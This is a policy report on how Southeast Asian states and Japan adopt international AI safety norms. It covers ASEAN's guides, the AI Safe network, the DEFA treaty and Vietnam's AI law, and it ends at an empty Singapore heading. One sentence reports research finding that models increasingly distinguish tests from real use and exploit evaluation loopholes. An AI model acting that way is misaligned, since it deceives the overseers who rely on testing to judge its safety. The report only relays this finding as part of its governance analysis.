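# AI governance in Southeast Asia and Japan: trust, capacity and the adoption of international safety norms

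## The region, its institutions and the safety norms in question

AI governance consists of the laws, guidelines and institutions that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In Southeast Asia and Japan, people mostly use AI systems built by foreign companies, and governments mostly work from rules drafted in Paris, Brussels, London or Geneva. Governing AI there therefore largely means importing safety norms. These are shared expectations, binding or not, about how AI developers, users or governments should identify and limit harm from AI.

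### Eleven members and Japan

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Bangkok in August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 1999. Timor-Leste became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN. The eleven countries have about 700 million people and a combined output above $4 trillion, behind only the United States, China, Japan and Germany, according to The Globalist's *Southeast Asia as a Powerhouse* (2026).

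ASEAN's members differ greatly in size and income. Singapore, with just under six million people, produced about $89,000 per person in 2024, while Indonesia, with 282 million, produced about $5,000. Timor-Leste has about 1.4 million people and produces roughly $1,500 per person, according to International Monetary Fund figures in the *List of ASEAN countries by GDP*. An office of twenty AI testers would strain Timor-Leste's budget far more than Singapore's.

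Japan is not a member of ASEAN but has close ties to it. It has a trade agreement with the bloc and is a "dialogue partner", a formal status for outside states that ASEAN meets regularly. Japan also belongs to the G7 and to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 mostly rich members include no Southeast Asian country. Japanese officials therefore help write norms that most Southeast Asian officials first see as finished texts. For example, the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began under Japan's 2023 presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

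### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's leaders signed its Charter in Singapore in November 2007. Its principles include non-interference in members' internal affairs, and Article 20 bases decisions on "consultation and consensus" (ASEAN, 2007). In practice, a proposal passes when no government blocks it. If ministers cannot agree, the question goes to the Summit of heads of state or government, which may choose another way to settle it.

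The ASEAN Charter allows some members to go ahead while others wait only when they are carrying out economic commitments, and only if all members first agree to the arrangement, known as the "ASEAN Minus X" formula. The Charter's annex of ministerial bodies, last updated in December 2025, places the digital ministers in the economic pillar and the defence ministers in the political-security pillar (ASEAN, 2007). Some members can therefore carry out a digital trade rule before others do, but the Charter offers no such formula for a rule on military AI.

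ASEAN has no power to make a member comply. Article 5 of the ASEAN Charter requires each state to take the measures needed to meet its membership obligations, including passing domestic legislation. But serious breaches, and disputes that other procedures have failed to resolve, go to the Summit for a decision. The government at fault takes part in the Summit, and the Charter does not prescribe fines, suspension or expulsion. Economic agreements come closest to being enforceable, since members can bring disputes about them under a separate protocol. Even there, the Secretary-General's role is to monitor compliance and report to the Summit.

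Funding also limits the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta. Members fund its operating budget through equal annual contributions, so Timor-Leste owes as much as Singapore. What the poorest members can afford effectively limits how much the Secretariat can spend on specialists. ASEAN can draft a text on AI and get every member to agree to it, as it has with its voluntary guides, but the members have to do almost all of the work that follows.

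### Two uses of "Indo-Pacific"

Much of the region's AI diplomacy uses the label "Indo-Pacific", which Tokyo and ASEAN use differently. Japan promotes a "free and open Indo-Pacific", a phrase the United States, India and Australia also adopted in some form, according to The Strategist's *The long and winding way to the Indo-Pacific* (2019). In that usage, the term implies support for the rule of law, open sea lanes, and cooperation among states committed to both.

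ASEAN adopted the word later and dropped most of that content. Its leaders issued the *ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific* at their Bangkok summit in June 2019. The document uses the term as shorthand for "the wider Asia-Pacific and Indian Ocean regions", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *In 2019, has ASEAN redefined Indo-Pacific* (2019). ASEAN (2019) named its own "centrality" as the underlying principle, meaning that cooperation should run through meetings ASEAN convenes, such as the East Asia Summit. China takes part in those meetings. ASEAN's version appeals to common interests rather than shared values, according to The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN unites in claiming centrality in Indo-Pacific region* (2019), which also noted that Beijing suspected other countries' Indo-Pacific schemes of serving an American policy of containment. When a Japanese official and an Indonesian one both endorse "Indo-Pacific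 cooperation on AI", they may have different participants in mind.

### The norms at issue

The oldest of the texts is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles. It sets five principles for everyone who deploys or operates AI and makes five recommendations to governments. Operators should manage risk at every phase of a system's life and be able to explain and answer for what it does. A 2024 revision added that there should be mechanisms for people to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to follow them. In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a version drawn from the OECD principles, which extended their reach beyond the OECD's membership. As a G20 member, Indonesia's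 government has therefore supported much the same principles.

The AI summits produced a second set of norms, aimed mainly at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union said frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, according to the text reproduced by Rappler. Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024, accepting a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which those risks become severe, according to the statement reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration at the same summit took note of a set of safety commitments by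 companies.

Later summit texts placed fewer demands on signatories. The Paris statement of February 2025 dealt chiefly with access, energy, jobs and open models, and on safety it mostly noted the earlier voluntary commitments (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its declaration contains no request that anybody test a model (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Signatories recognised or took note of voluntary platforms, including a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks, so a government gave up very little by endorsing it. The United States and China both did so, and late additions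 brought the total to 91 (The Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law for companies that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk and sets duties accordingly. Governments elsewhere don't have to follow it, but many borrow from it, an example of what scholars call the "Brussels effect". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects the objections to such borrowing, which are that other societies have different norms and economies and often lack the means to enforce rules of this kind. The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through its Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the law firm White & Case, so a ministry that copied the original may now have a rule that the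 EU has since changed.

The last group of norms is the management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), above all ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation's procedures meet the standard, but this is not evidence that a given model behaves well.

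### Who was in the room

The OECD principles began with an expert group of more than 50 people that met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The only Southeast Asian on the OECD's list of the group's members is a manager from Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. Japan had two professors in the group, and a Japanese ministry official contributed from outside it. By December 2023, eight states outside the OECD had adhered to the principles, and Singapore was the only one from the region (OECD, 2024). Eighteen months later the number had reached ten, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

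The Global Partnership on AI is an intergovernmental body that now works through the OECD. By the OECD's count, it has had 46 members since February 2026. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian state on the list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. New members need the consent of all existing members.

The summits drew more of the region in. Japan endorsed every text in the table.

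| Text | Southeast Asian governments behind it |
|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Singapore (as of December 2023) |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | Singapore |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore |
| Paris, February 2025 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore |

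Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste and Vietnam do not appear in it. Malaysia and Vietnam are among the region's larger economies, so small states' lack of diplomats to send does not fully explain the absences.

Signing is also a loose measure of influence. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the summits' scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the panel gave only technical feedback. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025), in *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, judge that the United States, Europe and China dominate the conversation on AI safety and that Southeast Asian voices are underrepresented. The lists support this judgement, except in Singapore's case. Singapore's government has begun to produce its own norms, notably the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda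 for technical AI safety that reflects the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Officials from its digital regulator make the case for this agenda in the OECD's *Strengthening global AI safety*. Singapore's participation should not be treated as the region's, though, because no other member gave it a mandate to speak for them, and a city-state with its income has little reason to worry about rules that are expensive to run.

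### From signature to consequence

Adoption of a norm has four stages, which differ greatly even for a simple norm such as "test a model before release".

A government endorses a norm when it signs a statement containing it. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore did so in Seoul, but the ministers' promise on external evaluation covered frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", so it commits a country with no frontier developer to almost nothing.

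Transposition means writing a norm into domestic guidance or law, which requires making it specific. Officials must choose which models the norm covers, what the tests should look for and who pays. They must also decide what "release" means when a company in California serves a model over the internet to users in Manila. A country that imports its AI may well place the duty on the buyer instead of the developer, so that a hospital or bank has to test a system before using it.

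Implementation begins when a body with staff applies the rule. Someone has to run the tests, or at least read the developer's test report closely enough to spot a poor one, and that takes engineers, computing power and access to the model. Enforcement means penalizing breaches, for example by fining a firm that skipped a test, ending its contract or making it withdraw the product.

A country can stall at any of these stages. It can also benefit from a norm without passing through them, as when a bank in Bangkok tests its systems because a European client insists. Lists of signatories and statutes cover only the first two stages, and even full adoption does not guarantee safety. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also report that most risk management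 worldwide is still voluntary. Weak enforcement is therefore common worldwide, and Southeast Asia should not be marked down for it as a local failing.

### Capacity, strategic trust and hedging

Two conditions strongly influence how far states adopt a safety norm. The first is capacity, meaning the staff, money, computing power, access to models, data and legal authority that a state needs to apply the norm. Ministers in Seoul acknowledged their "different domestic capacities" but made the same pledges. Strength in one part of capacity does not easily make up for weakness in another. For example, a regulator with a strong statute cannot judge a test result if it has no engineers, and a university laboratory that has the engineers lacks the power to make a company hand over a model.

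The second is strategic trust, a government's confidence that another state will not use cooperation, information or dependence against it. It differs from citizens' trust in chatbots and from the "trustworthy AI" of the OECD text, which concerns the systems themselves. For example, a foreign institute might offer to test a model that a finance ministry wants to use on tax records. The institute needs sample data and a description of the ministry's systems to test the model properly. The ministry may have full confidence in the institute's engineers and still refuse because it doubts the government behind them.

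Where trust in the large powers is limited, governments often hedge, which means they keep working ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. ASEAN does this in its regional text on the Indo-Pacific, which is open to both Washington and Beijing. Endorsing the New Delhi declaration is poor evidence of hedging, since both rivals had endorsed it too. Choices that require giving something up, such as whose chips a country buys or whose testers it lets in, are better evidence.

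Capacity and trust also affect each other. A state with its own testers can check a foreign supplier's safety claims. The less a state can check for itself, the more it has to rely on others' assurances, and the more it matters whom it trusts.

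## How ASEAN turns international principles into regional agreements

ASEAN's digital ministers released the bloc's first guide to AI governance in February 2024. ASEAN has since added a second guide, a roadmap, a five-year digital plan, a declaration on a safety network and, in November 2026, a treaty that covers AI among other digital matters. Only the treaty is legally binding. The other documents are soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and declarations that carry no legal penalty.

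### From working group to summit

An AI proposal can pass through four levels. Officials from the member states first discuss it in the Working Group on AI Governance. It can then go to the digital senior officials, to the digital ministers, who usually meet each January, and finally to the leaders at their summits. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, a reluctant government has several chances to soften the text.

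The working group is the newest of the four. The 2024 Guide called for such a group, according to StrategicRISK, and VOV World reported that the ministers agreed to form one at the Singapore meeting where they released the Guide. A year later, in ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), they widened its remit to cover AI policy, safety, laws, regulations and standards, in support of the senior officials. The declaration also encourages ASEAN's other bodies to consult the senior officials about AI projects but does not oblige them to, so a health or transport committee could still proceed without consulting them.

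The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) took a less orderly route. The ministers endorsed it as a project in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, and the leaders adopted a declaration in Kuala Lumpur that October, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) by MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian state agency that hosted the work. In January 2026 the network went back to the ministers, who still had to settle the details. Malaysia held ASEAN's rotating chair in 2025 and had made the network one of its economic priorities. The chair lasts only twelve months, which gave Malaysia a reason to get the declaration signed by the October summit and leave the budget for later.

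The two guides and the roadmap went to ministers but not to ASEAN's leaders. A leaders' declaration has more political weight than a ministers' guide, but no more legal force.

### The 2024 Guide

National Law Review lists the seven principles in the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. They overlap heavily with the five the OECD adopted in 2019.

| OECD principle, 2019 | Nearest heading in the ASEAN Guide |
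|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human-centricity (in part) |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Human-centricity; fairness and equity; privacy and data governance |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Robustness, security and safety | Security and safety; robustness and reliability |
| Accountability | Accountability and integrity |

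ASEAN's technical principles match the OECD's almost word for word, but the political principles differ. The OECD's second principle called for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. None of these appears in ASEAN's headings, which is unsurprising because ASEAN includes one-party states and an absolute monarchy.

Similar headings do not prove direct borrowing, because many AI codes used the same ones by 2024. Singapore's influence is easier to trace. The contents list in ASEAN (2024) divides a company's duties into internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework used the same four headings in the same order. The Guide's risk assessment template also draws on a self-assessment guide from Singapore's data protection commission,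 according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. That commission is part of the digital regulator that provided the only Southeast Asian member of the OECD's expert group, so the OECD's ideas probably reached ASEAN largely through Singapore.

Under the Guide, a company assesses the risk of each AI system by estimating how probable harm is and how severe it would be for the people affected (*A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*, The ASEAN Magazine). The company uses these estimates to rate the risk as low, medium or high, and the rating determines how closely people must supervise the system. For high-risk systems, the Guide recommends a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which the software only advises and a person decides. For lower-risk systems, a person may monitor the system and step in when needed, or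 the system may run alone. The company repeats the assessment over the system's life.

A lender in Cebu might use one model to score loan applications and another to sort customer emails. A loan officer should decide each application, because a wrongly refused loan can seriously harm the applicant. The lender can let the other model sort emails without human review, since a misfiled email wastes only a few minutes of someone's time.

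The lender does the rating itself, though, and a low rating saves it money on human reviewers. One Asia Lawyers (2026) point out that the Guide, unlike the EU's AI Act, has no category of banned systems and no definition of high-risk systems. The EU's Act classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever the lender's own assessment. Under the ASEAN Guide, two lenders could rate the same model differently and neither would break any rule.

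Honest companies also have to consider the cost of the checks, and the template alone runs to about thirteen pages. A study by the Singapore research institute ISEAS (2024) warned that the checks would fall disproportionately on small firms and raised doubts about finding the staff to run them. About 97% of ASEAN's businesses are micro, small or medium-sized, according to the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*. The Guide makes some allowance for this by letting companies fit their governance to their size and capacity. That is sensible, but it also allows a small clinic to do less than a large hospital to govern the same dangerous tool.

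### What the 2025 texts added

The 2024 Guide covers only what it calls traditional AI, in commercial and non-military uses. It left out generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and sound, although ChatGPT had been released more than a year earlier. The ministers addressed generative AI in an Expanded Guide in January 2025.

The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* lists six risks from it:

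- mistakes and anthropomorphism, which is the habit of treating a chatbot as a person
- factual inaccuracies
- deepfakes
- infringement of intellectual property
- breaches of privacy and confidentiality
- embedded biases

The text also covers frontier and systemic risks, which more advanced models might pose. This makes it the first ASEAN guide to address the concerns raised at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

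The 2024 text is mainly a manual for companies, while the Expanded Guide recommends policies to governments. The last four items in the contents of ASEAN (2025), numbered six to nine, are security, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), safety and alignment research (alignment means making models behave as intended), and AI for the public good. Singapore's May 2024 framework for generative AI has the same four items under the same numbers. This is the second time the region has adopted a structure that Singapore had already tried at home, so Singapore has much more influence here than its one vote in eleven would suggest.

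The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap*, which runs from 2025 to 2030, is also for governments. Its priorities include stronger AI skills in the public sector, partnerships, digital infrastructure, community engagement, secure data-sharing platforms and dialogue on governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. Most of these concern capacity. ASEAN (2025) designed the Roadmap to complement the two guides and to account for each member's needs and capabilities, so it does not set one pace for all members.

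In Hanoi in January 2026, the ministers placed all this under a broader plan, the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2026–2030. Members are supposed to use it when they update their national digital strategies, which makes it one of the few formal links between regional texts and domestic policy. Only one of the ten points in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) is mainly about AI governance. That point sets no deadlines or targets. It promises "policy harmonisation" and joint safety efforts led by the working group, along with shared advice on AI infrastructure and sandboxes, which are controlled trials supervised by a regulator.

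### ASEAN AI Safe

ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe, a regional AI safety network, on 26 October 2025. The declaration opens with the members' shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential of Artificial Intelligence" while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing disciplines together and supporting the development of national and regional safeguards. Participation is voluntary, and nothing the network produces will bind a member.

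These functions are narrower than the network's name suggests. In London or Tokyo, an AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models and develops methods for testing them. CADE's list of functions does not include testing, and it gives the network no right to demand information from developers. A member that wanted to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Khmer could use the network to find someone who knows how to check, but could not count on the network to do the checking.

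The network also has little independence. It exists to support the senior officials and the working group, and the Hanoi declaration lists it as a "supporting mechanism" under the working group's lead. *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025) describes plans for a dedicated secretariat in Malaysia and a Governing Council of ASEAN senior officials. The officials the network advises would then also direct it. This should keep its work relevant to what ministries want, but it makes unwelcome findings about a member's own systems unlikely to become public. The declaration names civil society, academia and industry as partners, so criticism might come from them.

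The leaders left ministers to work out a sustainable funding model and assigned Malaysia to draft a formal proposal. Equal contributions from member states, as for ASEAN's main Secretariat, would keep the budget small. If Malaysia or outside partners paid instead, the network could grow faster, but it would depend on their continued interest.

The timetable for the ASEAN AI Safety Network has slipped. In August 2025, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, expected the network to be formally established by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In October, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave a similar date for the regional headquarters (reported in Engku Ab Latif, 2025, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*). On 17 January 2026, Gobind announced that the digital ministers had endorsed the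 leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), included no opening date, staff numbers or budget.

Six months later the network still did not formally exist. Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, said in Shanghai on 18 July that it "will be formally established within this year". He called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network, but mentioned no director, staff, funds or publications. The network's visible progress by that summer consisted of a declaration, an endorsement and a host city. However, a speech may leave out details, and a body can do useful work before it formally opens.

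ASEAN can avoid such delay. Its regional computer emergency response team, which shares warnings about cyberattacks, is now fully operational and has every member on its information platform, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026). The team's task is easier to define, since every government wants to hear about an attack and the information comes in a standard form. AI Safe has no equally obvious first product, but the digital ministers could choose one when they next meet, in Brunei in January 2027.

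### DEFA and the Manila summits

Ministers signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and covers digital trade, cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026). It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

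"Legally binding" describes the treaty as a whole, but what each clause requires depends on its wording. A state that must allow a certain kind of data transfer breaks the rule if it doesn't, while a state that only has to cooperate can comply by attending meetings. In July, Kao's account put AI in the second category. He described DEFA's treatment of it as "cooperation in emerging technologies", with a particular focus on AI, that prepares for later regulation. DEFA is therefore unlikely to turn the principles of the 2024 Guide into duties that one member could enforce against another.

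The agreement could still affect AI safety indirectly. A Singaporean laboratory that tests a Vietnamese hospital's software may need records from that hospital, and predictable rules on data transfer would make them easier to get. Because DEFA is an economic agreement, ASEAN's dispute settlement and the "ASEAN Minus X" formula can also be used for it, while neither applies to the AI guides.

Safety was a minor part of the rest of the Manila agenda. The Philippines, as chair, had prepared a leaders' declaration and action plan on AI-powered growth for small businesses, which Kao said in July was meant for adoption at the November summit. On 17 November, ASEAN and India committed to using AI responsibly and ethically in disaster management, including risk assessment, early warning and response coordination, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*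 (2026). Malaysia also used the meetings to urge closer work with China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

Singapore takes the chair in 2027, and its announced plans continue in this direction. They include shared AI tools, easier use of data across borders and more help for small firms that want to use AI (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore has more experience of testing AI than any other member, so it could do a lot for AI Safe if it chose to. But leaders of countries that worry about being left behind have more to gain at home from help for small firms than from a testing protocol.

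### Whether voluntary texts change anything

Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) points out that ASEAN's documents cannot impose obligations or sanctions unless members agree to them by treaty, and that the AI guides cannot override local law. Each member adopts as much of the guidance as its capacity allows. But AI harms cross borders, so people in a well-regulated country are still exposed to harms from badly regulated ones. The article therefore favours a common regulation as a safety net, and cites ASEAN's binding 2002 agreement on transboundary haze as an example.

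Online fraud shows why the border problem is serious, and the criminals behind it will not follow a guide written for responsible companies. Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia have used AI to automate their work, according to KRI (2025), a Malaysian think tank. It puts the losses from such scams at $18–37 billion in 2023 and cites an estimate that criminals trafficked more than 200,000 people to carry them out.

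A treaty probably would not reach them either. Fraud and trafficking are already crimes in both countries, but enforcement is lacking. The haze agreement is a discouraging precedent. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, ratified it only in 2014, and severe smoke covered the region again the following year. A binding agreement helps only when governments are able and willing to apply it. KRI itself recommends more modest joint work on capacity, incident monitoring and data sharing, with each country moving at its own pace.

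Defenders of voluntary texts say they are meant to be this flexible. *Advancing Responsible AI*, from ASEAN's business advisory council (ASEAN-BAC), argues that ASEAN's strength lies in aligning values across different national contexts rather than in harmonising policy, although the ministers in Hanoi promised policy harmonisation. The council has an obvious interest in light rules. Turobov (2025), who analysed 85 policy documents and communiqués from 2017 to 2024, goes further and argues that a patient, collaborative "grand strategy" is making the region a force in AI policy. These documents show what governments wrote, but governments can issue consistent communiqués without acting on them.

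ASEAN is also less unusual here than its critics imply. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that states generally decide how to negotiate and carry out soft-law commitments on AI, even when companies and civil society take part. The OECD principles and the summit declarations also depend on willing governments.

The dispute is about whether anyone uses the texts, and the evidence that companies do is weak. The 2024 Guide includes six use cases, among them the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian ride-hailing firm Gojek and Singapore's education ministry. These show that its methods can work in large organisations. But the cases appeared in the Guide itself, so they describe what the organisations were already doing, and two of the six come from Singapore's government. In his July speech, Kao called the Guide a "baseline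 standard" but did not say how many firms apply it. A count of companies that have completed the risk template, or a case where one changed or dropped a system as a result, would be much better evidence.

Evidence that ministries use the guides is mixed. In 2025 KRI urged Malaysia to sponsor programmes that would help members put both guides into operation, which suggests that they were not already doing so. Similar wording in a national document is weak evidence of influence. Malaysia's national guidelines have seven principles for responsible AI, the same number as the ASEAN Guide, but these come from a national roadmap that began in 2021, three years before the Guide.

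The evidence better supports the claim about shared vocabulary, at least among the officials who write regional texts. Malaysia designed AI Safe around the two guides and the Roadmap. When ASEAN's ministers met their Japanese counterpart in January 2026, they planned to match the Hiroshima Process code against the Expanded Guide, according to ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026). Without a regional text, Japan would have had to compare the code with eleven sets of national documents, and some of those documents did not exist.

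Shared terms can make later rules easier to develop, but each government still has to write and apply those rules. The Lowy Institute's article argues that members would need national AI offices, with funding and technical help for the weaker ones, before ASEAN's approach could take hold. Malaysia has had such an office since December 2024, and KRI counted it among only a few ASEAN countries with a dedicated AI body. Elsewhere, a digital ministry handles the Guide along with broadband, online scams and undersea cables.

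## How Southeast Asian governments turn principles into national rules

ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary, so binding rules for companies in the region come from national governments. Vietnam has passed a single AI law for all sectors. Singapore relies on sector regulators and voluntary frameworks. Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines began with guidelines and then started work on statutes, while Indonesia chose to act mainly through presidential regulations.

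### Vietnam's comprehensive law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It was the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). It replaced the AI provisions of a digital technology industry law that the Assembly had passed only months earlier.

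*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP's official translation, 2026) covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations but exempts systems used only for defence, security or cryptography. Most duties fall on "providers", who put a system on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use one in their work. If a hospital in Hanoi buys diagnostic software, the hospital is the deployer and the company whose brand is on the software is the provider, even if another firm trained the model inside it.

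The law has three risk classes. High-risk systems can significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or the public interest and national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems before use. For medium- and high-risk systems, they must prepare a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal.

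Vietnam's Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. The portal issues an identification code automatically when a provider submits its declaration, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A system can therefore go live before any official has read the declaration. Providers generally don't have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data.

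High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must complete it before the system enters service and repeat it after any significant change. A registered outside body must assess some systems, and providers may assess the others themselves. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact in Vietnam, and they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there if outside certification is mandatory.

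Vietnam's definition of high-risk AI is broad enough to cover a great many products, but the prime minister's Decision 33 narrowed it sharply by limiting the high-risk duties to systems on a list (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The decision took effect on 15 August 2026 (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). The list covers six sectors: education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, the courts, and transport, which alone has 31 types of system. Listed systems include surgical robots, software that automatically ranks learners, and systems that approve or reject registrations in religious affairs (VGP, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). Software that screens job applicants, which the EU treats as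 high-risk, does not belong to any of the six sectors.

Many entries on the high-risk list apply only when the AI's output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. A company can therefore avoid the high-risk duties by having an employee sign off on each result. An inspector would find it hard to tell from the paperwork whether that employee ever rejects one.

The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia judges in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that Vietnam took many of the concepts in its AI law from the EU's AI Act. The risk tiers, the split between providers and deployers, and the conformity assessments all have clear EU counterparts.

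Vietnam's law also differs a good deal from the EU's. It prohibits certain acts, whereas the EU bans certain kinds of AI system. Its bans on deceiving people with simulated events and on exploiting vulnerable groups resemble European ones. Vietnam added a ban on fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order, but did not adopt the EU's specific bans on scraping facial images or on real-time biometric identification by police. Two of the law's eight chapters are largely industrial policy, including a national AI fund and vouchers for computing power. The prime minister draws up a list of important applications in essential sectors that must run on national AI infrastructure.

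Vietnam left out the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models. Its law mentions them as models the state should invest in and develop. The provider of a foreign chatbot still has to tell users they are talking to AI, put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio and video, and report serious incidents. But nobody has to test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user build a weapon.

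The incident rules are among the law's most precise. Under Decree 142, providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for other serious ones. A follow-up report is due within 15 days.

Penalties are much vaguer. The law provides for administrative sanctions, prosecution and compensation, but it sets no fines and leaves the details to the government. In November 2026 the government announced Decree 401, which sets fines for the digital technology industry of up to 200 million dong (about $7,600) for an organisation. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu'à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) lists offences such as withholding data from an industry database, obstructing research and lying to obtain subsidies. None of these is a breach of the AI law's requirements, such as the duty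 to carry out a conformity assessment. Le Courrier du Vietnam reports that the decree takes effect on 22 November, but Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 330* (2026) describes another decree, which sets penalties for breaches of cybersecurity and data protection rules and could apply to an AI system that misuses personal data.

The authorities have stronger tools than these fines. They can suspend or recall a system, and they must publish their sanctions. A bank that had to switch off its lending software for a week would probably lose far more than 200 million dong. When a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if it followed every rule, and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer.

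Officials have had little time to use these powers. The ministry opened the portal on 28 August 2026, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), almost four months after the decree that relies on it took effect. Systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Companies can test a system in a sandbox, and regulators may then accept the results as proof of conformity or reduce the company's duties. Eligible Vietnamese generative AI systems can take part, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026).

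### Singapore's frameworks and supervisors

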